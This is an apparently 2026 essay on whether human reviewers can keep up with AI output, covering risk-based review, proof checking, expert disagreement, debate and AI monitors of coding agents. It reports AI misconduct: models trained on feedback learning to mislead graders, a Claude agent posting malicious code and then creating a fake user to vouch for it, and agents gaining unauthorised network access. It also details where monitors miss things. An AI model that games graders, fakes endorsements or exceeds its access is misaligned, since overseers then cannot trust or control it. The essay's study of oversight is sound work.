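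Naito's argument excludes work that an outside test can check, so none of this refutes it. But this does weaken the evidence for the argument, because most of the data on overwhelmed reviewers come from software, where such tests are common. Researchers have not yet shown that reviewers of medical or legal work face anything like a threefold rise in volume.

### Sending reviewers where the risk is

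A team that can't read every output can choose which ones to read based on risk. In the first insurance example, the quarter of letters chosen for risk contained half of the errors, so checking them stopped twice as many errors as checking a random quarter would have.

Osmani would base the amount of review on the damage a mistake could do. A change to a configuration file might get an automatic check and a glance, while a change to the payment system would get tests, two AI reviewers, a security check and a review by the person responsible for that system.

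Software can help sort AI output for review. Dao, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, studied 33,707 pull requests written by agents, about 28% of which were merged almost instantly. Their model uses simple features, such as file types and the size of the change, to predict which pull requests will need a lot of work from reviewers. This would help a team plan its reviews, but effort is a poor measure of risk, since a one-line change to a payment limit takes seconds to read and could cost a lot of money.

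The policing paper objects that nobody can reliably label uses as high or low stakes in advance. Summarizing an incident report may look like paperwork, but a supervisor may rely on the summary to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. An AI that sorts incoming reports can seem routine even though it might repeatedly put one type of crime at the bottom of the list. Many small uses can also together change what a police force knows and how it makes decisions.

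These examples show that labels will sometimes be wrong. An insurer that sorts its letters by risk should therefore also review a random sample of the "low-risk" ones, and reconsider the label whenever staff start using an output for something new. But the examples don't show that spreading reviewers evenly across all outputs would work better. If a police force treated every use as high stakes, as the paper suggests it might, its officers would again have to review everything. The paper recommends pausing operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until better evidence exists, which would remove the need for review but also any benefit from using the AI.

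### Producing less

Organisations can also limit output without a pause, and they may lose less by doing so than it seems. Osmani cites data from the analytics company GitClear in which daily AI users produced about four times as much code as non-users, but were only about 12% more productive than they had been a year earlier. The figures don't support Osmani's conclusion that teams get four times the code for a tenth more value, because the first figure compares different people, and those who took up AI may always have written more. But if even half of the extra code is of little use, a team loses little by not producing that half.

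A practical way to do this is to require more from submitters before their work joins the queue. Osmani suggests refusing to review any change that lacks a stated purpose, test results or proof that somebody ran the code. Osmani also suggests instructing agents to keep each change small.

The insurer has less control over its queue, because customers decide how many claims to send. For now this helps the insurer, because using AI to draft replies doesn't create more claims. But if customers start using AI to write appeals, as applicants in Japan did with patents, the four clerks who could comfortably check 200 letters a day may have 500 to check.

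## Can people judge work they could not have done themselves?

Reading every output doesn't help a reviewer who can't tell good work from bad. People can judge work beyond their own ability if there is a quick, reliable test of whether it is right, and computers now provide one for even the hardest mathematical proofs. Strategies and research plans have no such test, and experts often disagree about them. Critiques and debates by AI systems can help a reviewer, but most of the evidence for this comes from questions with known answers.

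### Why checking can be easier than doing

A hard sudoku might take half an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a couple of minutes. The checker confirms that the printed clues are still in place and that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. This takes no skill at sudoku, so the checker avoids the policing paper's dilemma of having to either know the answer already or work it out.

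Some answers are harder to check, even in sudoku. If the AI reports that a puzzle has no solution, the reviewer has no completed grid to check and has to rule out every possible one. Similarly, our clerk can check a sum in a letter against the policy, but has to read the whole file to confirm that the AI overlooked nothing.

Now suppose the insurer asks an AI for a five-year plan to start selling pet insurance. No set of rules separates good plans from bad ones. The company will learn how the plan worked only after spending the money, and will never learn how a rejected plan would have done. A manager reading the plan has to estimate what vets will charge, how many owners will buy and how competitors will respond. Writing a good plan requires the same judgements, so a manager who couldn't write one will struggle to recognise a bad one.

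### Reading the theorem instead of the proof

Mathematicians used to check a proof by reading it, which could take experts months. A proof checker such as Lean does most of this work for them. The author writes the proof as computer code, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails. This works for proofs of any length, including those written by an untrusted AI.

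One example is the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions came via Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that every input for which the function equals zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of exactly ½. Few people could have judged a long conventional proof, but Lean's public library expresses the hypothesis in about a line of code, which many mathematics graduates could compare with a textbook.

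People still have to compare the formal statement with the intended problem, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not be what anyone meant. The Navier–Stokes problem shows how much can depend on one word. anaguma (2024), in *anaguma's Shortform*, a forum thread that has continued into 2026, describes OpenAI's result as a blowup "with smooth forcing", meaning that a fluid can reach infinite speed even though the outside force pushing it stays smooth.

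The result would be easy to prove if the force did not have to be smooth. One could invent a flow whose speed becomes infinite after one second, then calculate the force that would produce it. That force would normally become infinite too. If a formal statement required the force to be smooth only before the speed became infinite, Lean could accept this construction as a proof, and a news report about it might read the same as a report of the real result.

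The reviewer also has to check the definitions behind the statement. Lean's library defines 1 divided by 0 as 0 so that every division has a value. A formula containing a fraction can therefore mean something unexpected when the denominator is zero. A proof can also rely on added assumptions or contain placeholders for missing steps, though Lean can list both.

This takes far less time than reading the proof, but the reviewer must know the subject. It is easiest when other people have already written the definitions, as with the zeta function. If an AI supplies 50 pages of new definitions along with its theorem, the reviewer has to read those too.

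A reviewer can confirm that a theorem is true without understanding why. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discusses a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a question about the limits of quantum computers, that an AI system improved twice before Lean accepted the final version. Clark points out that people still need to understand such results. A mathematician who wants to use the method elsewhere, for example, needs to know why the proof works.

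### When the experts disagree

Research planning is much harder to review. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to judge 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

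The table shows how often two researchers preferred the same proposal when comparing two written for the same question. The last column gives a rough idea of what that agreement rate implies, assuming that one proposal really is better and that each researcher independently picks it with probability q. Two researchers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)².

| Preferences compared | Agreement | Implied accuracy (q) |
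|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 62% |
| All, after discussion | 49% | 50% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 80% |
| The same, with scores at least two points apart | 83% | 91% |

Researchers choosing at random would agree half the time, so the first two rows are hard to distinguish from guessing. Discussion alone did not raise agreement. It rose only when a researcher still felt strongly confident afterwards, which happened in fewer than one in five comparisons. The last row covers just 18 pairs.

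The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals, including pairs written for different questions. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and gave the proposals scores at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with that researcher's ranking 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The 77% is an estimate because often no other researcher had scored both proposals. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had, agreement was 83%.

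The other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at general agent tasks, scored too close to 50% to rule out guessing. Each model's score has a margin of about ten percentage points either way, so these comparisons are imprecise. Fable 5 also reached 69% on the 74 pairs written for different questions. On the other 18, Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, which the human researchers had been told not to focus on.

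The test measures agreement with experts. Nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE, so we don't know whether the experts were right, and a model with better judgement than theirs could have scored badly.

Disagreement like this makes review hard to evaluate. An organisation can't calculate a detection rate if its experts don't agree on which outputs are bad. One reviewer's approval also means little if the next reviewer might well have rejected the same output. Adding reviewers improves accuracy slowly. If each is right 62% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right 68% of the time.

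Some of the disagreement was avoidable. Based on the recorded discussions, Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal, 6% to confusing text and 9% to one researcher not knowing about earlier work. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* calculates that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. More time would probably have prevented many of these mistakes.

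But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. More reading time may not settle either kind. Settling the factual disagreements takes an experiment. For disagreements about weighting, somebody in charge has to decide what the organisation wants so that reviewers can at least apply the same standard.

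### Three ways to help the reviewer

AI can help by turning a judgement a person can't make into one they can. Suppose a second AI reviews the pet insurance plan and points out that the plan assumes vets' fees will rise by 3% a year, while the table it cites shows 8%. The manager might never have found this mistake but can confirm it by opening the table.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) trained a model to write critiques of code. For naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The model also invented problems, though people working with it invented fewer than it did alone. A critique is therefore most useful when it points to something the reviewer can look up. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain et al., 2025) found the same for AI-assisted fact-checking. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation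 and confidence, but their trust was more appropriate when they saw only search results and evidence.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them, whereas a critique gives the person only one AI's view of another's work. In theory, each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so a false claim should be harder to defend than a true one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this with questions about stories that the debaters could read and quote but the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any debate.

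Debate also seems to help, though less, when people already have opinions on the matter they are judging, as they often do. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Those who heard two AI systems argue were 4% to 10% more accurate than those who consulted a single one.

The researchers could score the judges because these questions have known answers. For the pet insurance plan, one AI might forecast 20,000 customers and the other 60,000, and neither could quote a passage that would settle the disagreement. A dishonest debater might also build an argument so long that its opponent can't find the faulty step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a form of debate designed to prevent this, but the supporting argument is mathematical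 and relies on assumptions about the problems being debated.

The third method is to divide the work into parts small enough for a person to check. For example, the plan's total cost might come from 40 separate figures, each with a source. The checklist in the Los Angeles court experiment divided up the legal requirements in this way, but both groups of students had it, so the experiment doesn't show how much dividing the work helped.

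Small error rates compound here as they do over an agent's steps. A manager who judges each figure correctly 98% of the time has only about a 45% chance of judging all 40 correctly. Parts that are each right on their own can also be inconsistent with each other. The marketing budget might assume 20,000 customers while the revenue forecast assumes 60,000, so someone has to check how the parts fit. Some parts, such as how competitors will respond, will be as hard to judge as the whole plan.

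### Work that only looks right

All these methods become harder to use if AI systems learn to impress reviewers whether or not their work is good. This is a central worry of Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in Toronto in November that such training rewards AI systems for scoring well instead of for helping, and that the systems are learning to game the grading.

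A system can raise its score either by doing better work or by making the flaws harder to see, and training reinforces both. Suppose a plan that admits its weaknesses scores 7 out of 10, while a plan that hides them scores 8 if the grader misses them and 2 if the grader finds them. If the grader finds them with probability d, the plan that hides them averages 8 − 6d, which is more than 7 whenever d is below about 17%. Training makes whichever behaviour scores higher more common, so this can happen without the AI intending to deceive anyone.

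The pressure to hide flaws is greatest where reviewers are worst at finding them. Sudoku doesn't have this problem, because every flaw is easy to find and only a correct grid scores well.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) provides the most direct evidence. After the researchers trained models on human feedback, people accepted wrong answers 24 percentage points more often on reading questions and 18 points more often on programming tasks. The models had become more convincing without getting better at the tasks. They were weak by current standards, and the people checking their answers had only a few minutes per question.

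More recent evidence is less direct. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had experts compare AI research proposals with human papers without knowing which was which. The AI proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Training on ratings could have caused this difference, but writing well may also be easier than having good ideas. Either way, a reviewer shouldn't take good presentation as a sign of quality.

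In Christiano's own example, an AI tried more actively to win approval. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code to a public software project, and the project's maintainer resisted. According to Field, the agent then created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request. It faked the kind of outside opinion that reviewers often rely on when they can't judge something themselves, though one case doesn't show how often this happens.

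The best reply is that developers can improve the grading. Instead of judging every plan from a quick reading, a grader could have experts spend a week on a random few, run experiments, or wait for results, and then penalise hidden flaws heavily. In the example above, if a plan caught hiding its weaknesses scored −12 instead of 2, honesty would earn a higher score on average as long as the grader caught more than 5% of such plans. Training on these scores would favour stating a plan's weaknesses openly, which would also make the human reviewer's job easier.

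Christiano seems to accept part of this. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, answering other critics in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), argues that AI systems with alien motives can still follow instructions safely where it matters. If so, a reviewer could rely on an AI's work even if the AI had not learned to care about exactly the right things.

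Heavier penalties work only if somebody eventually finds the flaw. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, warns that further training can also make an AI better at evading its checks, which would lower d again. A grader can still catch a wrong sum in a letter by comparing the letter with the policy. But the evidence that would expose a hidden flaw in a five-year plan may not exist until the fifth year, by which time the developer will have trained many newer models on graders' first impressions.

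## Can AI systems do the reviewing instead?

AI systems can take over much of the reviewing, and on some work they already catch more errors than people do. An AI monitor (a model that checks another AI system's outputs or actions) can read everything without getting tired. But in one published test, Anthropic's monitor for coding agents missed about one in six of the dangerous actions that agents attempted in real sessions. A second monitor will often miss the same errors as the first, and an organisation won't learn about those errors unless somebody looks for them. Human reviewers therefore still have work to do, though much of it becomes checking the monitor.

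### A fast filter, then a slower one

Auto mode, which replaced most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a monitor, lets many actions through unchecked. The software automatically approves reading and searching files, which can't break anything, and edits inside the project folder, which developers can inspect afterwards. Other actions, such as running a command or fetching a web page, have to pass the monitor first.

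Anthropic explains that the monitor works in two stages. In the first, a model gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to block an action, without reasoning, and is instructed to block if in doubt. Most actions pass, but if the model flags one, it reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If no user is present, it ends the session.

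The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Including them made the monitor worse at spotting actions that went too far. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and makes the agent's own account less likely to influence the decision. Our clerk has a similar problem when the AI's valuation of a carpet is the first figure on the screen.

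In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates from two sets of real actions. One contained 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. The other contained 52 actions in which an agent tried to do something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage can release an action that the first has flagged, but it can't catch one that the first let through. Adding it therefore reduces false alarms and increases misses.

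The low false alarm rate matters because overreaching is rare. Suppose 10,000 actions reach the monitor and ten of them go too far. At these rates, the two stages together would block about eight of the ten, along with 40 harmless actions, so five blocks in six would be mistakes. The fast filter alone would block about 850 harmless actions. No user would put up with that many interruptions, and even 40 would be annoying if each needed a person's answer, but after a mistaken block the agent usually needs only one more attempt.

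The 17% figure is much less certain than the 0.4% figure. It comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic says the sample is small because a case counts only if Claude tries something dangerous in a real session and somebody records it.

That requirement may also make the monitor look better than it is. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or where it was flagged afterwards, so the sample leaves out overreaching that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set when deciding how cautious to make the fast filter, and a monitor tends to do better on cases it was tuned on. In the August comparison with 1,053 human testers, the monitor missed 11% of the commands, but they were chosen to be clearly dangerous.

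In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. Suppose a clerk asks the insurer's AI agent to tidy up a claim file, and the agent starts deleting photographs that look like duplicates. A monitor could correctly identify the deletion but treat "tidy up" as permission for it. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

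These mistakes may be hard to eliminate, because whether an action is acceptable depends on what the user meant. The launch post, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warns that risky actions may get through when the user's intent is ambiguous or when Claude has too little information about the system it is working on. The post also recommends running agents in isolated environments even with the monitor on.

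### AI code review

An AI code reviewer reads a proposed change to a program and comments on lines that look wrong, such as a faulty calculation or a security hole. The developer decides what to do about each comment, so this kind of monitor advises a person instead of replacing one.

According to Osmani, Anthropic reports that its engineers marked fewer than 1% of its review tool's findings as incorrect. That is a good sign, but engineers in a hurry may ignore wrong comments without marking them. The tool raised the share of Anthropic's code changes that got a substantive review from 16% to 54%. If such reviews catch half the errors in the changes they cover, the share of all errors caught would rise from 8% to 27%. Most of the benefit would come from reviewing changes that were previously only skimmed.

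Developers don't act on every correct comment from an AI reviewer. *BitsAI-CR* (2025), a study of an AI reviewer at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, found that 75% of the reviewer's comments were correct. Developers later changed only 26.7% of the lines it flagged in Go, the company's main programming language. Some correct comments are presumably too minor to be worth a change.

Some AI review tools miss fewer bugs than others but raise more false alarms. Osmani cites a benchmark in which Greptile caught 82% of bugs and CodeRabbit caught 44%, with Greptile raising more false alarms. Suppose a program has 100 bugs, and one tool finds 44 of them and raises 46 false alarms, while a second finds 82 and raises 190. If dismissing a false alarm takes five minutes, developers using the second tool spend 12 more hours on false alarms and find 38 more bugs, which is about 19 minutes per extra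 bug. That time is worth spending on a payment system but probably not on a prototype.

However, a team can't rely on a benchmark alone for the answer. When an engineer tried four tools on 146 real code changes, Greptile raised almost no false alarms about correctness. Osmani advises teams to measure the tools on their own code.

### When two checkers miss the same error

A second monitor can catch mistakes that the first one misses. It helps less if the two have correlated errors, meaning that they tend to miss the same mistakes. If the first monitor misses a share m of the mistakes, and the second misses a share s of those, the share that gets past both is m × s.

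Suppose two checks each miss 10% of errors on their own. If the checks are independent, the second misses 10% of what the first missed, so 1% of errors get past both. If the second misses half of what the first missed, 5% get past both. Of the insurer's 200 wrong letters, two would go out in the first case and ten in the second.

The broadest study of whether models make the same mistakes is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Models agreed more often if they came from the same developer, were built on the same base, or were more accurate.

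This figure measures how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, but the insurer needs s, which is how often the second is wrong when the first is. The figure still suggests that models go wrong for shared reasons, and that the two most accurate models may not be the best pair. If two monitors each miss 4%, and the second misses 70% of what the first missed, 2.8% gets through. If two weaker monitors each miss 10%, but the second misses only 20% of what the first missed, 2% gets through.

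More recent work finds the same pattern among AI judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge, at scoring work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the mistakes that one decision model made with high confidence, even at high reasoning effort. Upgrading to each vendor's more expensive model didn't remove the correlation either.

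A mistake in this study means a departure from the human raters' scores, so when the judges made the same mistake, they may sometimes have been right and the raters wrong. The judges may also have read the criteria too literally, or not known conventions that the raters took for granted. The data can't separate these explanations. If the problem is unstated conventions, writing them down would help more than adding another judge.

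When two monitors agree, their answers don't show whether both are right or both are wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) exposes some shared errors by pairing each claim with its logical opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. A monitor that accepts both must be wrong about one. The insurer could ask its monitor in separate queries whether a policy covers a loss and whether it does not, and send the letter to a clerk if the monitor answers yes to both. This check doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, but it can't catch a monitor that gets both questions wrong.

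The same researchers tested probes, which are small programs that read a model's internal activity instead of its answer. Across different models, the probes' errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' answers, and harder to detect.

In the trial of four code reviewers, the tools flagged 617 different places in the code, and 93.4% of these were flagged by only one tool. Osmani takes this as a strong argument for using several different reviewers, but the overlap could also be this low because every tool missed most of the bugs. If all the flags had been real bugs, and the tools had found them independently at equal rates, each tool would have caught only 4% or 5% of the bugs. The true figure is probably higher, because the tools look for different things and some flags must have been false alarms. The trial counted only what the tools found, so it didn't measure how many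 bugs all four missed.

A second check adds most when it relies on different evidence. Another language model reading the same letter and policy may well misread the same ambiguous clause, but a ten-line program that compares the account number with the customer's record can't make that mistake. In Anthropic's test, the human testers stopped hardly any of the dangerous commands that the monitor had allowed, even though Kelly and colleagues found that people struggle with different tasks from models.

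### How AI developers monitor their own agents

AI companies now use AI monitors to check their own staff's agents, at volumes no group of people could read. OpenAI records what each internal coding agent sees, the commands it runs and its written reasoning, and has one of its strongest models read the whole record. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system covered tens of millions of agent sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off a moderate-severity alert and went to safety and security staff, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level.

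That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for people to investigate properly. Many came from deliberate tests by OpenAI's own staff, so there were even fewer real problems. The monitor checks an agent's actions after they happen, which puts both it and the staff on the loop. Faster checks could eventually run before an agent acts.

OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every incident that employees reported separately. This is limited evidence of a high detection rate because the reported incidents aren't a random sample. Employees mostly notice obvious problems, such as a missing folder, and a monitor is likely to catch those too. Both may miss a subtle change to a calculation, so correlated errors can again make a check look better than it is.

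Anthropic checks AI actions both before and after they happen. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists automated monitoring of past sessions, reviews of code changes, isolated environments and classifiers that block actions.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, shows that AI reviewers can search a large number of transcripts but can also miss some. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations, after a configuration mistake connected them to the real internet. Because speed mattered, Anthropic used AI agents for its first search, which scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for outside evaluators.

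Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious. Reading the flagged transcripts at one minute each would have taken about 80 people a year.

Finding the four known incidents again was a useful but small test of the scan. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The earlier failure is more instructive. The monitor never received the transcript of the fourth incident, so it would have missed it even with a perfect detection rate. This was a problem of coverage, and it was discovered only because people assembled the records for another purpose.

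### What outside reviewers found

Anthropic's August report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that this was up from "very low".

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the rating was probably right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version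 led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. If, as they reasoned, the risk is low mostly because models can't yet do much damage, keeping it low will depend more on monitoring as models improve. That gives some reason to doubt that monitoring will keep up with AI.

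Some monitoring may get harder at the same time. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's researchers worry about relying on a model's outputs and written reasoning, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

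Lindsey's team is therefore building monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, in part by translating it into text. Anthropic already runs such monitors in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Human oversight did no better in a review of Google DeepMind's work. In 2025 the lab published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy) for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of the argument was that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do severe harm.

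Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) object in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that DeepMind never specified what this oversight consists of. They also find the comparison with employees weak, because AI systems work faster and at greater scale, many copies can fail in the same way at once, and their output may exceed what people can realistically review. Human reviewers are subject to automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure.

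The reviewers add two cases in which ordinary controls failed without any stealth. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In 2024 a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

Barrett and colleagues set out to argue that the system was unsafe, and they had little contact with Google DeepMind. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. Their criticism of human oversight is based on argument and past accidents, but the experiments on permission prompts and AI-assisted diagnosis support it.

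### Who checks the monitor?

Some people conclude that AI must now oversee AI. Emre Kazim argues in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026) that people can't supervise systems making millions of decisions a second. Kazim proposes that people set the rules and thresholds, and that independent AI systems watch for violations and escalate the serious ones. Kazim runs a company that sells AI governance software and presents few measurements, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's experience supports the point about volume.

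Critics compare using AI to review AI to letting the police investigate themselves. If we need a monitor because we don't trust the AI, we seem to need something else to check the monitor, and then something to check that. Kazim answers that the monitor must be independent of the system it watches. The studies of correlated errors suggest that this is harder than it sounds, because a model from another company may still miss the same errors.

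Monitors sometimes fail without anyone noticing. The commentary on Anthropic's risk report mentions an eleven-month gap in one of the company's classifiers that Anthropic hadn't spotted earlier. CrowdStrike's update had passed an automated check, and the company later traced the failure partly to a bug in that check.

Despite the critics' argument, a person can be the final check on an AI monitor, within limits, because checking the monitor takes much less work than checking everything it reads. A random sample of 1,000 letters measures an error rate about as precisely for a million letters as for 10,000, so the human work need not grow with the volume. But a sample that size will usually miss a fault that affects one letter in 10,000, and the person reading it must be able to recognise an error.

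Sampled audits are still needed to check whether an AI monitor works, because its own alerts can't show what it missed. Kazim dismisses these audits as inadequate for systems this fast, and they are inadequate for stopping a bad action. Osmani's approach seems more sensible. AI reviews everything first, while people sample, audit and keep the decisions where a mistake would be serious. Osmani also warns that if one model writes the code, another reviews it and a third approves it, the models' confidence may make the team confident in a change that nobody understands.

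The evidence favours this arrangement for high-volume work where errors take a recognisable form, such as coding agents' commands or routine letters. The evidence is weaker for critical systems, where Anthropic says its own monitor is no substitute for careful human review. It hardly applies to research plans or business strategies, because experts disagree too much for an audit to establish how often a monitor is wrong. AI is more useful in those cases for pointing out facts that a person can look up.

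Even for routine letters, the insurer has to be careful how it combines the monitor with the clerk. Suppose a monitor for letters had the same error rates as Anthropic's check. Given 10,000 letters, 200 of which contain errors, it would flag 166 of the wrong letters and 39 of the correct ones. The clerk would then read 205 letters instead of 10,000, which at five minutes each would take about 17 hours instead of 833.

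But if the clerk can release flagged letters, some of the errors will get out. A clerk who recognised only 60% of the flagged errors, the rate assumed earlier for unaided review, would stop about 100 wrong letters, fewer than the 120 caught by reading everything without a monitor. To stop more than 120, the clerk has to uphold more than 72% of the correct flags, which should be achievable if the monitor marks the exact sum or clause that led to the flag. The clerk could also spend some of the 816 hours saved on letters that the monitor passed.

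## Will human review become unnecessary as AI makes fewer mistakes?

For much routine work, reviewing every output will cost more than it saves once errors are rare, and reviewers may introduce more errors than they correct. The case for dropping review is weaker where a single error can do great damage. An organisation also can't know that its errors are rare unless somebody keeps checking. Medicine and transport have so far removed some human checks and kept others.

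### The value of one review

Suppose a clerk at an American insurer reviews a letter that an AI has drafted. Let p be the AI's error rate, d the clerk's detection rate and f the clerk's false alarm rate. An error that reaches the customer costs the insurer L, a wrong correction costs K, and the review itself costs c in wages. On average, one review is worth

V = p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × K − c

The table assumes the clerk catches half the errors and wrongly changes 1% of the correct letters, a wrong correction costs $200, and each review costs $3.

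| Error rate (p) | Loss per error (L) | Harm prevented | Harm from wrong corrections | Value of one review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1,000 | $10 | $2 | about +$5 |
| 0.2% | $1,000 | $1 | $2 | about −$4 |
| 0.2% | $100,000 | $100 | $2 | about +$95 |

When the AI becomes ten times more accurate, a review that used to earn $5 loses $4. Even a clerk who caught every error would lose the insurer about $3 a letter, because only $2 of harm per letter is left to prevent. Review would lose money even if labour were free, because the clerks in the second row cause $2 of harm for every $1 they prevent.

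With these costs, review breaks even at an error rate of about 1% if an error costs $1,000, and about 0.01% if it costs $100,000. An improving AI will therefore pass the break-even point for cheap errors long before the one for expensive errors.

If an AI's work is as good as a person's, that is a reason to check both equally strictly, which could mean reviewing both or neither. *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time* (Buzby, 2026) describes a trial in which cardiologists checked both AI and human drafts of heart scan reports and couldn't tell them apart.

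### Do people make good AI worse?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people alone, an AI alone, and the two together performed. To compare results on different scales, it used Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

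| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a human reviewer does. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. When the same researchers used pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

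Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to overrule it. If that is right, AI will gradually overtake people at more tasks as it improves, and people will be worse at judging when to overrule it on those tasks. Doctors in the heart-sound experiment had this trouble, scoring 81% with help from an AI that scored 90% alone.

The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that most of them used simple classifiers, not today's language models. The problem does not seem to be fading, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect either way in the studies from 2022 and 2023. The same team's follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), finds that people with AI do better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever does better alone, the person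 or the AI (g = −0.35).

Comparison with "the better of the two" is a demanding test, because an organisation often doesn't know in advance which will be better. These experiments also mostly measure accuracy or quality, not how much harm errors cause. A reviewer who makes five trivial answers wrong but stops one disastrous one lowers accuracy, yet may still be well worth paying.

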